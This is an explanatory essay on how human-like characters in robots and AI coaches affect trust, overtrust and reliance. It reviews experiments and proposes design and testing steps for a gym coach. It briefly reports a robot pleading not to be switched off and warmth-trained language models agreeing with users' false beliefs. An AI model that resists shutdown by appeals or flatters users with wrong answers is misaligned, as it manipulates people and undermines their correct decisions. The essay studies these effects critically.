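In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and others tested whether a group of three small humanoid robots could exert peer pressure. They used Solomon Asch's task, in which a person says aloud which of several lines matches another in length after hearing the rest of the group give the same wrong answer. The 43 children, aged seven to nine, gave the right answer 87 per cent of the time when alone and 75 per cent with the robots. Of their wrong answers with the robots, 74 per cent matched the robots'. The 60 adults gave in to a group of people but not to the robots.

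Distraction could explain some of the children's extra mistakes, but distraction alone would not explain why they so often chose the same wrong line as the robots. Most of their answers were still right, but a coach for schools should avoid having several characters agree on anything a child ought to judge for herself. The result is less reassuring about adults than the paper's title suggests, because comparing lines is easy and adults can trust their own eyes. In a staged emergency, where the right answer was less obvious, some adults have followed a robot the wrong way.

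A robot can influence people by pleading instead of giving orders. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Aike Horstmann and others told participants they could switch off a Nao robot after a session with it. In some sessions the robot begged them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on. The other 30 switched it off, but took about twice as long as people whose robot made no plea.

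Participants had a free choice and little reason to care either way, so leaving the robot on was not disobedience. They hesitated longest when the robot had behaved like a machine until then, so surprise may have contributed as much as sympathy. Still, an exercise company could easily use the same trick by having a coach on its cancellation page say it will miss the customer. This might keep some subscriptions for a while, but the coach's claim would be as baseless as saying "I'm so proud of you."

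### Sharing the squat rack honestly

The gym's coach does not need to plead or pretend to be human. The following lines use methods that worked in the experiments and do not require anyone to believe something false.

| What the coach says or does | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| "I'm the gym's booking assistant, an AI. Someone is waiting for the rack at seven." | A real person benefits, and the user knows it |
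| "If you finish by seven, I'll keep Thursday's slot free for you." | A conditional promise |
| Keeps the slot free on Thursday | The promise was true |
| "You finished at 7:15, so I've released Thursday's slot. Finish on time next week and I'll hold one for you again." | Taking advantage has a cost, and the user can recover from it |

The last line is milder than the unforgiving partner in the worked example, whose permanent punishment keeps the arithmetic simple. A gym member may overrun because she dropped a weight or misread the clock, so S++ is a better model: it tentatively forgave lapses and punished only prolonged defection. The coach might excuse the first late finish, provided everyone knows the rule. It should never penalise someone for stopping to deal with pain or to put the weights down safely.

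The first line must also be literally true. If the coach mentions a waiting member when the rack is free, regular users will soon notice and stop believing the coach. The coach needn't name the waiting member, and in most gyms it shouldn't.

Nobody has tested these lines together, and people in Osaka and Ohio may respond differently. To test them, the company could randomly assign racks to the talking coach or to a plain screen that displays the same bookings, promises and penalties, and compare how many minutes people overrun. The plain screen is essential because the rule about Thursday's slot may account for the whole effect, in which case the gym doesn't need to pay for the character.

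## How a social character changes reliance in safety-relevant settings

The gym's coach can do little damage when it manages a squat rack, but it could injure someone by telling her to add ten kilograms to the bar while her back is already rounding. A character that makes people more willing to follow its advice could make that injury more likely. The company therefore needs to know whether a face, a voice or a warm manner makes users follow good advice, bad advice or both.

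Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defined terms that researchers still use. Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as taking the agent's advice. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since someone may trust a system and still lack the time to switch it on. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

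Trust can be miscalibrated in two ways. Overtrust leads people to rely on a system more than its competence warrants. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty's navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse means rejecting a system that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

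Trust can also be too general. A user may have good reason to trust the coach's squat count but no reason to trust its opinion of her knee. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between functions in this way. The coach's friendly manner is present in everything it says, so it could easily make that distinction harder for her to keep.

### When fewer errors do more harm

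Suppose an adviser gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. When the user decides for herself, she is right 60 per cent of the time. She accepts 70 per cent of the advice from a plain screen and 90 per cent from a character. In both cases, she is as likely to accept wrong advice as right advice.

| | Plain screen | Character |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 20 × 0.7 = 14 | 20 × 0.9 = 18 |
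| Her own mistakes after rejecting advice | 30 × 0.4 = 12 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 |
| All errors | 26 | 22 |

With the character, the user makes four fewer errors overall but follows wrong advice four more times. If following wrong advice is c times as harmful as one of her own mistakes, the total harm is 14c + 12 with the plain screen and 18c + 4 with the character. The two are equal at c = 2, and above that the character does more harm than the plain screen. With the exercise coach, the user's own mistake might be staying at a weight that is too light, which wastes a session. Following a wrong instruction to add weight could injure her back, which is far more than twice as bad.

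In general, the break-even cost is

c = (1 − q) / (1 − p)

where p is the share of advice that is right and q is the share of her own decisions that are right. The rise in acceptance cancels out. A more persuasive character only multiplies whatever good or harm the advice was already doing. If the advice were right 95 times out of 100, the break-even cost would be 0.4 / 0.05 = 8. If it were no better than her own judgement, the break-even would be 1, and a persuasive character would have nothing to offer.

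She makes fewer errors if she can tell good advice from bad. If she accepts 90 per cent of the right advice but only 50 per cent of the wrong advice, she follows 10 wrong recommendations and makes about 7 mistakes of her own. That total of about 17 errors is lower than in either column of the table. Experiments on reliance should therefore separately record how often people follow right and wrong advice, but few do.

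### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known experiment on overtrust in robots used a fake fire (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*). Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the procedure. Volunteers, mostly students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. For some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers filled in a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, and an alarm went off. When the volunteers came out, the robot was lit up in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

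All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. That group is small, but all 13 would be unlikely to follow the robot if the true rate were much below 75 per cent. The researchers then tested other robot failures on a few more volunteers. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave by the safe route they had used to enter.

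Following the robot to the back exit may have been reasonable, because someone facing smoke doesn't know where the fire is and a building's emergency robot might have that information. The dark-room test is better evidence of overtrust. Neither test shows that anything human-like about the robot made people follow it, because the researchers didn't compare it with a less human-like guide, such as an illuminated arrow, which might have drawn just as many people.

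Later figures are lower. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports a virtual evacuation with remote participants. Either one robot led them all the way to an exit, or several robots stood along the route and pointed. The table shows how many followed.

| What the person had seen | One robot leading | Several robots pointing |
|---|---|---|
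| No mistake and no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake by the robot | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | under 12% | 3% |

Here a mistake did reduce following, and a crowd reduced it more. Wagner, who also worked on the 2016 drill, notes that a physical robot in another team's evacuation influenced only about 12 per cent of people to follow it. He says his own laboratory has had mixed results when trying to confirm its simulations with physical robots. The drill's 100 per cent following rate is therefore a poor guide to how many people would follow a robot in a different building.

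*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people relied on the robot more in the smoke-filled corridor than in the simulations because they felt real fear, which may lead people to hand responsibility to the robot. That is plausible, but it is also easier to ignore a robot from home than after just meeting it in a corridor.

In a simulated emergency run by Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), a robot gave directions that contradicted the movement of the crowd. People were more likely to follow the robot's directions when it offered an explanation, even an uninformative one. This is the evacuation result most relevant to a talking character. The effect of a human-like body is much less clear. In 2022, Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues still called its influence on evacuees speculative in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*.

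### Vehicles that seem to have someone inside

*The more you know* (2019) explains that a driver who distrusts automation may keep driving manually when the car would drive more safely, while one who overtrusts it endangers herself and everyone nearby.

In 2014, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley tested whether people trust a car more when it is human-like. People in a driving simulator used an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. According to *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, they trusted the vehicle to perform more competently when it had more human-like features.

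A name does not improve a car's steering, so if people trusted two equally capable cars to different degrees, they misjudged at least one of them. The experiment can't show which one. People may have trusted the plain car too little, in which case the voice brought their trust closer to the right level. To find out, researchers would have to make both cars fail in ways that drivers could notice, time how long drivers took to grab the wheel, and count how often they took over when the car was driving well.

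On a factory floor, the person at risk from a vehicle is usually outside it. In *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Trust in an Industrial Human-Robot Interaction*, Schreiter, Morillo-Mendez and colleagues (2022) seated NAO, a small humanoid robot, on a self-driving industrial truck as a pretend driver. Thirty-three people walked towards the truck in a corridor two metres wide and passed it three times, 19 with NAO aboard and 14 without. NAO turned its head to follow anyone who came within about two metres.

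Trust scores averaged 59.7 among people who met the truck with the driver and 52.5 among those who met it without the driver. The abstract describes this increase as significant, but the reported p value is 0.051 and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. The groups also had different proportions of women, with 13 of 19 in the group that met the driver and 5 of 14 in the other.

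Even if the increase in trust is real, it may be unsafe. A worker who sees NAO turn its head may believe that the truck has seen her and will avoid her, and so step closer than she should. Schreiter and colleagues acknowledge this danger and give the example of a truck that fails to brake. They measured trust only with a questionnaire, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone walked closer. The evidence from factories is also inconsistent, since the earlier industrial experiments by Roesler's group found that a human-like look or description could lower trust.

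### Advice that turns out to be wrong

Much of the research on advice is about how trust changes after mistakes. In 2012, Richard Pak and others gave people questions about diabetes with a plain decision aid, a more human-like one or no aid. The human-like aid mainly affected the trust of younger adults. In 2016, Ewart de Visser and others gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, an effect the researchers called trust resilience.

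Resilience helps when a good adviser makes a rare slip. When an adviser is getting steadily worse, resilience delays the moment when people notice.

In *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022) tested trust in a partner that was right 12 times, wrong 12 times and then right again. People initially trusted an AI more than a human, and their trust in the AI appears to have dropped more than their trust in the human when the errors began. Trust in a social robot was in between. The researchers see this as a sign that human-like features might help to prevent both overtrust and disuse. But participants saw only a picture of each partner, and trust scores for the robot did not differ significantly from those for the AI or the human.

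In the largest experiments that recorded decisions, people chose whether to fire a simulated missile (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*). Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each labelled as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared unlabelled, and participants had to remember its original label. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The researchers reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children, and the robot said it could be wrong.

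In the laboratory, 135 people initially identified 72 per cent of the targets correctly. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell to 54 per cent. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or projected on a screen. A second experiment put three versions online for 423 people:

| Version | Answers reversed when it disagreed |
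|---|---|
| Talking humanoid | 67.9% |
| Talking machine without a human shape | 68.9% |
| The same machine, giving its verdicts as text | 65.1% |

Talking and reacting added about three percentage points to overtrust, and a human shape added nothing further. Nearly all of the overtrust already occurred with a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. Removing the coach's face may therefore do little to make people think for themselves.

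The participants had good reason to listen to the robot, so these figures make them seem more gullible than they were. They were nearly guessing, with an average confidence of only about 55 per cent in their first answer, nobody told them whether they had been right, and the researchers had introduced the robot as an aid. Their one clue that it was unreliable was that it disagreed with them half the time. More worryingly, their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right.

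Social behaviour may matter more than appearance. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (2021) found that competent behaviour and warm behaviour each raised trust in a robot, and that human-like design did not change either effect. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether competence can make up for a lack of warmth, or warmth for a lack of competence. Eighty students took turns with a robot dog, controlled by a hidden operator, to search a yard for cubes that would help them crack a code. A competent dog found useful cubes, while an incompetent one found only one. An attentive dog followed the student, hopped about when the student found something useful and hung its head when she didn't. An inattentive one kept its distance and did not react.

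Each student then solved nine pattern puzzles. Before each answer, the dog stood beside the option it recommended, and five of its recommendations were wrong. Students whose dog had been both incompetent and inattentive followed the fewest wrong answers. Students followed a dog that had been incompetent but attentive about as often as a competent one. One student explained, "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is."

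This is the most direct evidence that social behaviour can make people follow a machine they have seen fail. The result needs replicating because the difference between the two incompetent dogs was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), although the questionnaire showed the same pattern much more strongly. Trust also lacked functional specificity. Students followed the competent dog's wrong puzzle answers as well, even though its ability to find cubes was little evidence that it could solve puzzles.

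Manor and colleagues suggest giving factory robots attentive gestures so that workers keep trusting them despite occasional errors. That seems like bad advice for any machine that can injure someone, because a worker who has just seen a robot arm miss its target should trust it less until someone finds out why.

### Medical questions and warmer language models

Acting on a wrong answer to a medical question can cause serious harm. In a 2018 study by Timothy Bickmore and others, 54 people put medical questions to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant and then reported what they would do. They completed 168 of 394 tasks. In 49 of those, the action they reported could have caused some harm, including 27 in which it could have caused a death. The study didn't compare the assistants with a source that had no voice, so it doesn't show that a voice made people more credulous.

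Those assistants often misunderstood the question or had no answer, which at least gave people a reason to look elsewhere. Language models answer almost anything fluently, so a wrong answer now comes with fewer warning signs, and human-like design may remove more of them. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review from December 2025, includes four articles on the subject, all of which report that patients trust medical AI more when it has human-like traits. Patients benefit from this added trust only if the answers are good, and warmth can make the answers worse.

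Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 3,667 replies from real conversations with chatbots and rewrote them in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models from 2024 on the warm replies, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, and compared each with its original version. The test questions had answers that the researchers could check:

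| Questions | Increase in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge and reasoning | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 points across all four tasks, from starting rates between 4 and 35 per cent. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which overstates the usual effect on plain questions. The increase did exceed 10 points where a warm reply is most tempting, reaching 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

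The researchers ran several checks on the cause:

- Training might have damaged the models in general. But the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- Warm replies were shorter, which might have left out useful information. After adjusting for length, the increase was still 7.0 points.
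- Any retraining might have had the same effect. The researchers retrained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
- A simple instruction to be warm, without retraining, also increased errors in those two models, though less consistently.

The cold-style comparison is the most convincing because it changes little except the tone. The results cover one training recipe and models that developers have since replaced, so a company should repeat the comparison on the model it uses. It shouldn't rely on general benchmarks to detect the problem, since they missed it here.

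Warmth can therefore do harm both by making users accept more wrong advice and by making more of the advice wrong. Suppose the character in the worked example raises acceptance to 90 per cent as before, but its warm training lowers the share of right advice from 80 to 73 per cent. The user now follows about 24 wrong recommendations and makes 4 mistakes of her own, for a total of 28 errors, compared with 26 with the plain screen. A fall of about 4.4 points in the accuracy of the advice is enough to cancel the character's advantage.

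No experiment has measured the increases in errors and acceptance together, and acceptance may not rise. Schimmelpfennig's group found that making a chatbot warm and human-like did not increase trust in a game with real incentives, and readers in the experiments by Anthis and colleagues trusted companion-like chatbots less. A company might therefore get the extra errors without making its chatbot more persuasive.

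### Which objections have researchers tested?

People who follow a robot in a staged fire may be trusting the experimenters rather than the robot, since a university is unlikely to let a machine lead its students into a real fire. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers who ran the drill considered that people may have sensed no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment.

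A virtual-reality study can deal with much of this. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues) describes one in which the robot first tells people to explore on their own and that they may use any exit. A gunman then attacks. In one group, the robot shuts down at that moment, which shows what people do without a guide. The paper describes the method but doesn't report how many people followed the robot, so this part of the objection still stands for evacuations.

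The missile experiments partly answer this objection in the case of advice. People who rated the robot as more intelligent gave in to it more often, which Holbrook's group take as a sign that they trusted its ability and were not simply deferring to authority. However, participants rated the robot after the task, and someone who has just followed it twelve times may call it intelligent to justify having done so. Stronger evidence is that people deferred at least as much online, where no experimenter was watching, although they may still have assumed that researchers wouldn't give them a useless partner.

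Another objection is that many studies record only what people say about their trust, including those of the factory driver and the partner who was wrong 12 times in a row. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, every participant had to press a mock emergency button after an industrial robot made a mistake. The researchers required this to make sure everyone had noticed the failure, but it prevented them from seeing who would have pressed the button unprompted.

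Stated trust and reliance can come apart. Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 100 people to choose, for each of 40 questions, whether they or a partner would answer. They report that a more human-like partner increased trust but not reliance. Their averages tell a messier story:

| Partner | Trust rating (out of 7) | Questions handed over |
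|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.72 | 19% |
| Robot | 3.30 | 28% |
| Human | 3.66 | 22% |

The robot received the lowest trust ratings and the most questions. In the main analysis, the "more human-like" partner was the supposed human, whom people trusted slightly less than the AI. The researchers excluded 11 people who had never chosen their partner, though such a study should count refusals to rely on a partner. The partner's response time affected trust and reliance much more than the partner's identity did.

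Wagner found a similar gap in evacuations, where records of people's movements often contradicted their own accounts. This objection is therefore well supported. Social behaviour did affect what people did in Manor's puzzles and Holbrook's online experiment, but one effect was borderline and the other was about three percentage points. Trust ratings alone cannot be used to predict how many people will follow a wrong instruction.

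However, human-like signals can also make a machine easier to predict, which would improve calibration. Wagner describes a comparison of signs, changing displays and arm gestures on evacuation robots, in which people tried to work out where each robot was sending them. A robot with several arms and a changing display was the clearest, which suggests that arms can be worth adding when they show people where to go. A follow-up found little difference between virtual robots, robots on video and robots in the room.

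Nobody has run the equivalent test on the factory truck. Schreiter and colleagues propose that a driver could use its gaze and gestures to show the truck's next move. But in their corridor, NAO looked at the person while the truck took one of three routes at random, so its gaze didn't indicate the route. A fair test would turn NAO's head towards the side the truck was about to take, and record how early people moved to the free side and how much room they left. If they moved sooner, the driver would make the truck safer even if trust ratings didn't change.

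## Designing and testing a character for safety-relevant use

Before the exercise company lets its coach recommend weights, it needs to know what users will do when a recommendation is wrong. The work has five steps: listing the decisions that could hurt someone, asking which of them need a character at all, limiting what the character claims, adding countermeasures, and deliberately giving people wrong advice under safe conditions.

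### List the decisions that could hurt someone

An ordinary risk assessment starts with the machine, so it finds faults such as an overheating battery but misses risks from the character's influence, such as a user adding ten kilograms because a friendly voice suggested it. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) assessed both kinds of risk for an imaginary robot teddy bear that chats with a child and lets her parents watch and listen through it. For each hazard, they recorded the risk, its level and a design change.

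Winfield and Winkle rated overtrust as a high risk for both the child and her parents. The child may not know when her parents are listening, so the bear should use their voices when they are and its own voice only when it acts alone. The parents may come to rely on the bear as a childminder, a danger Winfield and Winkle thought serious enough to justify removing that function. A team starting its own list of risks should also be prepared to remove functions.

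For the coach, the list might begin like this:

| The user's decision | How the coach could lead her into harm | First change to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Adding weight | The camera misses her rounding back | Give no advice on weight without a clear view |
| Continuing a set | The coach treats "my knee feels funny" as small talk | Let a fixed program end the set |
| Lifting alone | She assumes the coach would call for help | Add a tested alarm, or tell her there isn't one |
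| Leaving when the fire alarm sounds | She waits for the coach to tell her what to do | Silence the coach |

The list should include moments when something has already gone wrong. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites a Finnish analysis of 25 severe accidents with industrial robots and similar machines. Only about 20 per cent of them happened during undisturbed automatic running. Although a coach differs from an industrial robot, its team should still consider a blocked camera, a restart in the middle of a set and a second person walking into view.

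A character can harm users even when its advice is good. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) lists emotional dependence and disclosure of private information as well as misplaced trust.

### Ask whether the moment needs a character

For each decision on the list, the team should ask what a character would add to a light, a sign, a lock or a member of staff. In a fire, it may add nothing. Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, argue that legal liability and the danger of overtrust largely rule out robots as evacuation guides, and that robots already in the building should get out of people's way. Robots usually stop when they meet a crowd, but several stationary robots can obstruct a narrow corridor.

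They tested four alternatives on 56 people, who played a first-person game in which they escaped from a hotel past four robots. People ranked the robots' behaviour from 1 (best) to 4:

| What the robots did | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Pulled over to the side, using niches in the wall if there were any | 1.29 |
| Drove out along the wall | 2.25 |
| Stopped where they were | 2.91 |
| Took the shortest route, down the middle | 3.55 |

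When the corridor had niches and the robots drove past them, people felt more delayed, although nothing had blocked their path.

The experiment supports hiding over stopping, at least for young adults tested alone in front of a screen. It included no guide robot, so it can't show that hiding is safer than guiding. A guide that knows which staircase is on fire could save lives if people followed it, but in Wagner's simulations a crowd running the other way drew many of them away. Until a team has shown that people follow its guide when it is right and leave it when it is wrong, keeping out of the way is the better default.

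It is less clear how the coach should present its weight advice. The company could have the character count repetitions and give encouragement, and show the recommended weight as text on a plain panel. This may help less than expected, because people in the missile experiments deferred to a machine's text almost as often as to its voice.

### Match the role to what the machine can do

Just calling a machine a "teammate" can raise people's trust in it. Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues had 778 people work online with a commercial language model, presented as either a tool or a teammate. People trusted the "teammate" more and wrote to it more warmly, although it was the same model. The published summary gives ratings but not the number of errors people accepted, so the harm is still a guess. Even so, "tool" is the safer label for anything that can injure someone.

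The label may also matter less than designers hope. In *A Tool but not a Peer*, Fu, Lipman and colleagues watched groups work with a virtual agent that did not look human. People noticed its personality but judged its behaviour by whether it was useful to the team.

In *Responses to Robot Social Roles and Social Role Framing*, 84 people interacted with a simulated search-and-rescue robot that either simply connected them to other people or behaved more socially. Explaining the robot's role, which is different from promoting the robot, increased people's trust in it. Its social behaviour made them feel less afraid but more isolated. Less fear is a real benefit to someone trapped under rubble, so a less social robot isn't automatically better.

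The coach should claim only what its test results support. The company can check a claim such as "I count your squats and check their depth. I can't judge whether a weight is safe for your back", unlike "I'll look after you". Gestures can also suggest abilities. Manor and colleagues describe their earlier experiment with a robot resembling a desk lamp, which leaned towards people as they talked about their plans. People trusted its abilities more, explaining that its attentiveness implied competence.

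Attachment creates a different problem when a robot's job is to take damage in a person's place. Julie Carpenter of the University of Washington interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal specialists and reported in 2013 that some named their robots and felt anger or sadness when one was destroyed. They said these feelings did not affect their work. They may be right, but an operator who hesitates for a few seconds before sending a favourite robot towards a bomb might not notice or admit it.

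Describing a robot as human-like does not always make people more protective of it. Onnasch and Roesler (2019) gave people either a human-like or a functional description of a NAO robot, then asked them to donate money to save it from malfunctioning. In the first of two experiments, people who read the human-like description were less willing to donate.

Observing how people behave is a better test than interviewing them. In *Mate or weight?*, Law, Kasenberg and Scheutz built a puzzle like an escape room that people could solve only by handling a robot as an object. The exercise company could park its robot in front of a fire exit and time how long people take to push it aside.

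### Countermeasures and their tests

The simplest way to reduce overtrust is for the character to admit doubt. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. So a human-like "I" can sometimes reduce overtrust, provided the doubt is real. It may also help to state the system's error rate instead of its accuracy, because people in experiments on medical decisions then followed fewer of its errors.

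In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, largely because they overrated their own information. Trying to counter the drop in effort only by lowering trust in the AI would make this underweighting worse.

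Visible failures do not reliably warn users, as the smoke drill and the robot dog showed, so the coach should tell users when its advice is unreliable. If the camera loses sight of the user's back, the coach should say so and withdraw its advice on weight until the camera can see it again.

Prompts that ask people to check an AI's suggestions work better when they require some thought. In an experiment with 199 people that Zana Buçinca and others reported in 2021, some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They relied on wrong suggestions less with these designs than with ordinary explanations. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction will probably remove them.

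Delay alone is a crude way to discourage people from relying on a partner. Maehigashi and Yamada had a partner announce that it would need between 1 and 20 seconds to answer. The longer the wait, the fewer questions people handed over, both online and when 19 students sat beside a real robot. They may just have disliked waiting. The delay was also unrelated to whether the partner was right, so it would put people off good advice too.

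In 2015, Paul Robinette and others tested whether a robot could repair trust after a mistake by offering apologies, promises or extra reasons to trust it, using 319 people in a simulated evacuation. None of these worked straight after the mistake, but each could work when the robot next asked people to follow it. This should concern designers, because an apology can restore trust even if nobody has fixed the fault. After an error, the coach should ask for trust again only when the team has found the cause and retested the coach, and it should say what changed.

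Lowering users' trust on purpose is sometimes the right choice. Manor and colleagues cite work by Xu and Howard in which errors at the start of an interaction usually led to a lasting drop in trust. In a first session, the coach could misjudge a few recorded lifts and then explain each error. Too many errors would make people ignore good advice, so the company should measure both how far trust drops and how often people reject good advice.

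In an emergency, a fixed program should silence the coach character and switch to a siren, a light and a few prewritten words. The evidence for this switch is indirect. Even an empty explanation made people more likely to follow a robot in a simulated emergency, and a language model can produce unlimited explanations. A plain alarm can still be wrong, but it can't produce explanations that make people more likely to follow it.

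### Plant errors and count who follows them

Trust ratings can't show whether the countermeasures work, and Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, warns that people may adjust their answers to suit the experimenter. The team should instead record two rates:

- Rate of following wrong advice = wrong recommendations followed / wrong recommendations given
- Rate of rejecting right advice = right recommendations rejected / right recommendations given

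A company that shows its coach's advice beside a second opinion from similar software should test what happens when both are wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with two AI systems, reports that AI misled people on 1.7 per cent of the occasions when they were right at first. That rate includes occasions when the AI gave no bad advice. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, it rose above 10 per cent.

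Campagner et al. (2026) list related measures, including how often people who first disagreed with a system switched to its answer. This measure separates people who followed the advice from those who already agreed with it. However, asking people to decide before they see the advice also makes them think, as in Buçinca's experiment, so the team should do this in testing only if the finished product will do it too.

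The test needs to compare the character with a plain version that gives identical advice at the same moments, and ideally also with a version that gives no advice. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a study that is a good example. In it, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases, using an AI warning tool in four versions, one of which had the AI switched off. The AI's predictions strongly influenced their judgments, sometimes improving them and sometimes making them much worse. Because the cases were in the past, no patient was at risk.

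People testing the coach could load a real bar, with a supervisor who stops the session before anyone lifts. Each person should get only one deliberately wrong recommendation among several right ones, because someone who has already caught a few planted errors will be unusually suspicious of the next.

Suppose 60 people each get one wrong recommendation and nobody follows it. The true rate could still be about 5 per cent. If the true rate is r, the chance that nobody follows the advice in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, the upper 95 per cent bound:

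r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a character completes 60 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/60, or 5 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a failure, and one failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. The trials must be independent, so testing 30 people ten times each doesn't count as 300 trials. They must also resemble real use, since results from 300 calm students are weak evidence of how the character will perform with a tired member at ten at night.

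Few products will get a clean result, so the comparison with the plain version matters. In this invented example, 300 people use each version, and each gets one wrong recommendation and five right ones:

| | Character | Plain screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 45 of 300 (15%) | 24 of 300 (8%) |
| Right advice rejected | 180 of 1,500 (12%) | 300 of 1,500 (20%) |

The character makes people follow more recommendations, both right and wrong. To judge whether that is worthwhile, the team has to use the share of recommendations that are wrong in normal use instead of the share in the test. If 5 per cent of the coach's recommendations are wrong in normal use, then for every 1,000 recommendations the character leads people to follow 3.5 more wrong ones and reject 76 fewer right ones. The plain screen is better if following a wrong recommendation is more than about 22 times as harmful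 as rejecting a right one. Given the sampling error in the first row alone, that threshold could be anywhere from about 13 to 80. A back injury is surely worse than 80 wasted sets, so the company should use the plain screen for weights.

### What the standards cover

No standard will settle that choice for the company. In Britain, the main guidance on a robot's psychological and social effects is *BS 8611:2023* (2023), from BSI, the national standards body. It describes ethical hazards and ways to reduce them throughout a robot's life, and leaves physical safety mostly to other standards. It replaced *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), which BSI withdrew in March 2023.

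The 2016 edition defined an ethical hazard as a potential source of harm to psychological, social or environmental well-being. According to Winfield and Winkle, it listed 20 hazards, including deception and anthropomorphism. The revision updated the main table and two clauses to help users identify such risks. But the guidance includes no pass mark, and in 2020 Winfield and Winkle noted that there was no agreed way to measure overtrust. So the team has to choose its own limit, such as 1 per cent, before it sees the results.

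ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization, sets safety requirements for service robots. The 2014 edition was still in force in mid-2026, when the second edition was at the final-draft stage. An earlier draft of the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has clauses on mental stress, robots' autonomous decisions and people's awareness of robots, as well as batteries, stability and collisions, but none of its general headings mentions overtrust.

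The draft also excludes toys, medical devices and driverless industrial trucks, so it would not apply to the robot teddy bear or the truck with NAO at the wheel. It covers only robots, so it would not apply to an on-screen coach either. A robot coach could meet every limit on stability and collisions and still persuade someone to lift too much.

### When to redesign

Passing the planted-error test before launch does not guarantee passing it a year later. Winfield and colleagues cite evidence that many people become complacent after long, safe exposure to something dangerous. Better software can also make people complacent. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 CVs and varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI made less effort and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the worse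 one. The company should therefore repeat the test after every major update, with people who have used the coach for months.

Between tests, the coach should keep a local log of its advice, what its sensors detected and what the user did next. Winfield and Winkle recommend a similar data recorder for their bear, because without one nobody could work out what caused an accident. The company should also investigate cases where someone followed a wrong recommendation without getting hurt, as safety-critical industries do with near misses.

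Several patterns in the log or in users' reports should send the team back to the design:

- Users accept advice faster each month, although its error rate hasn't fallen.
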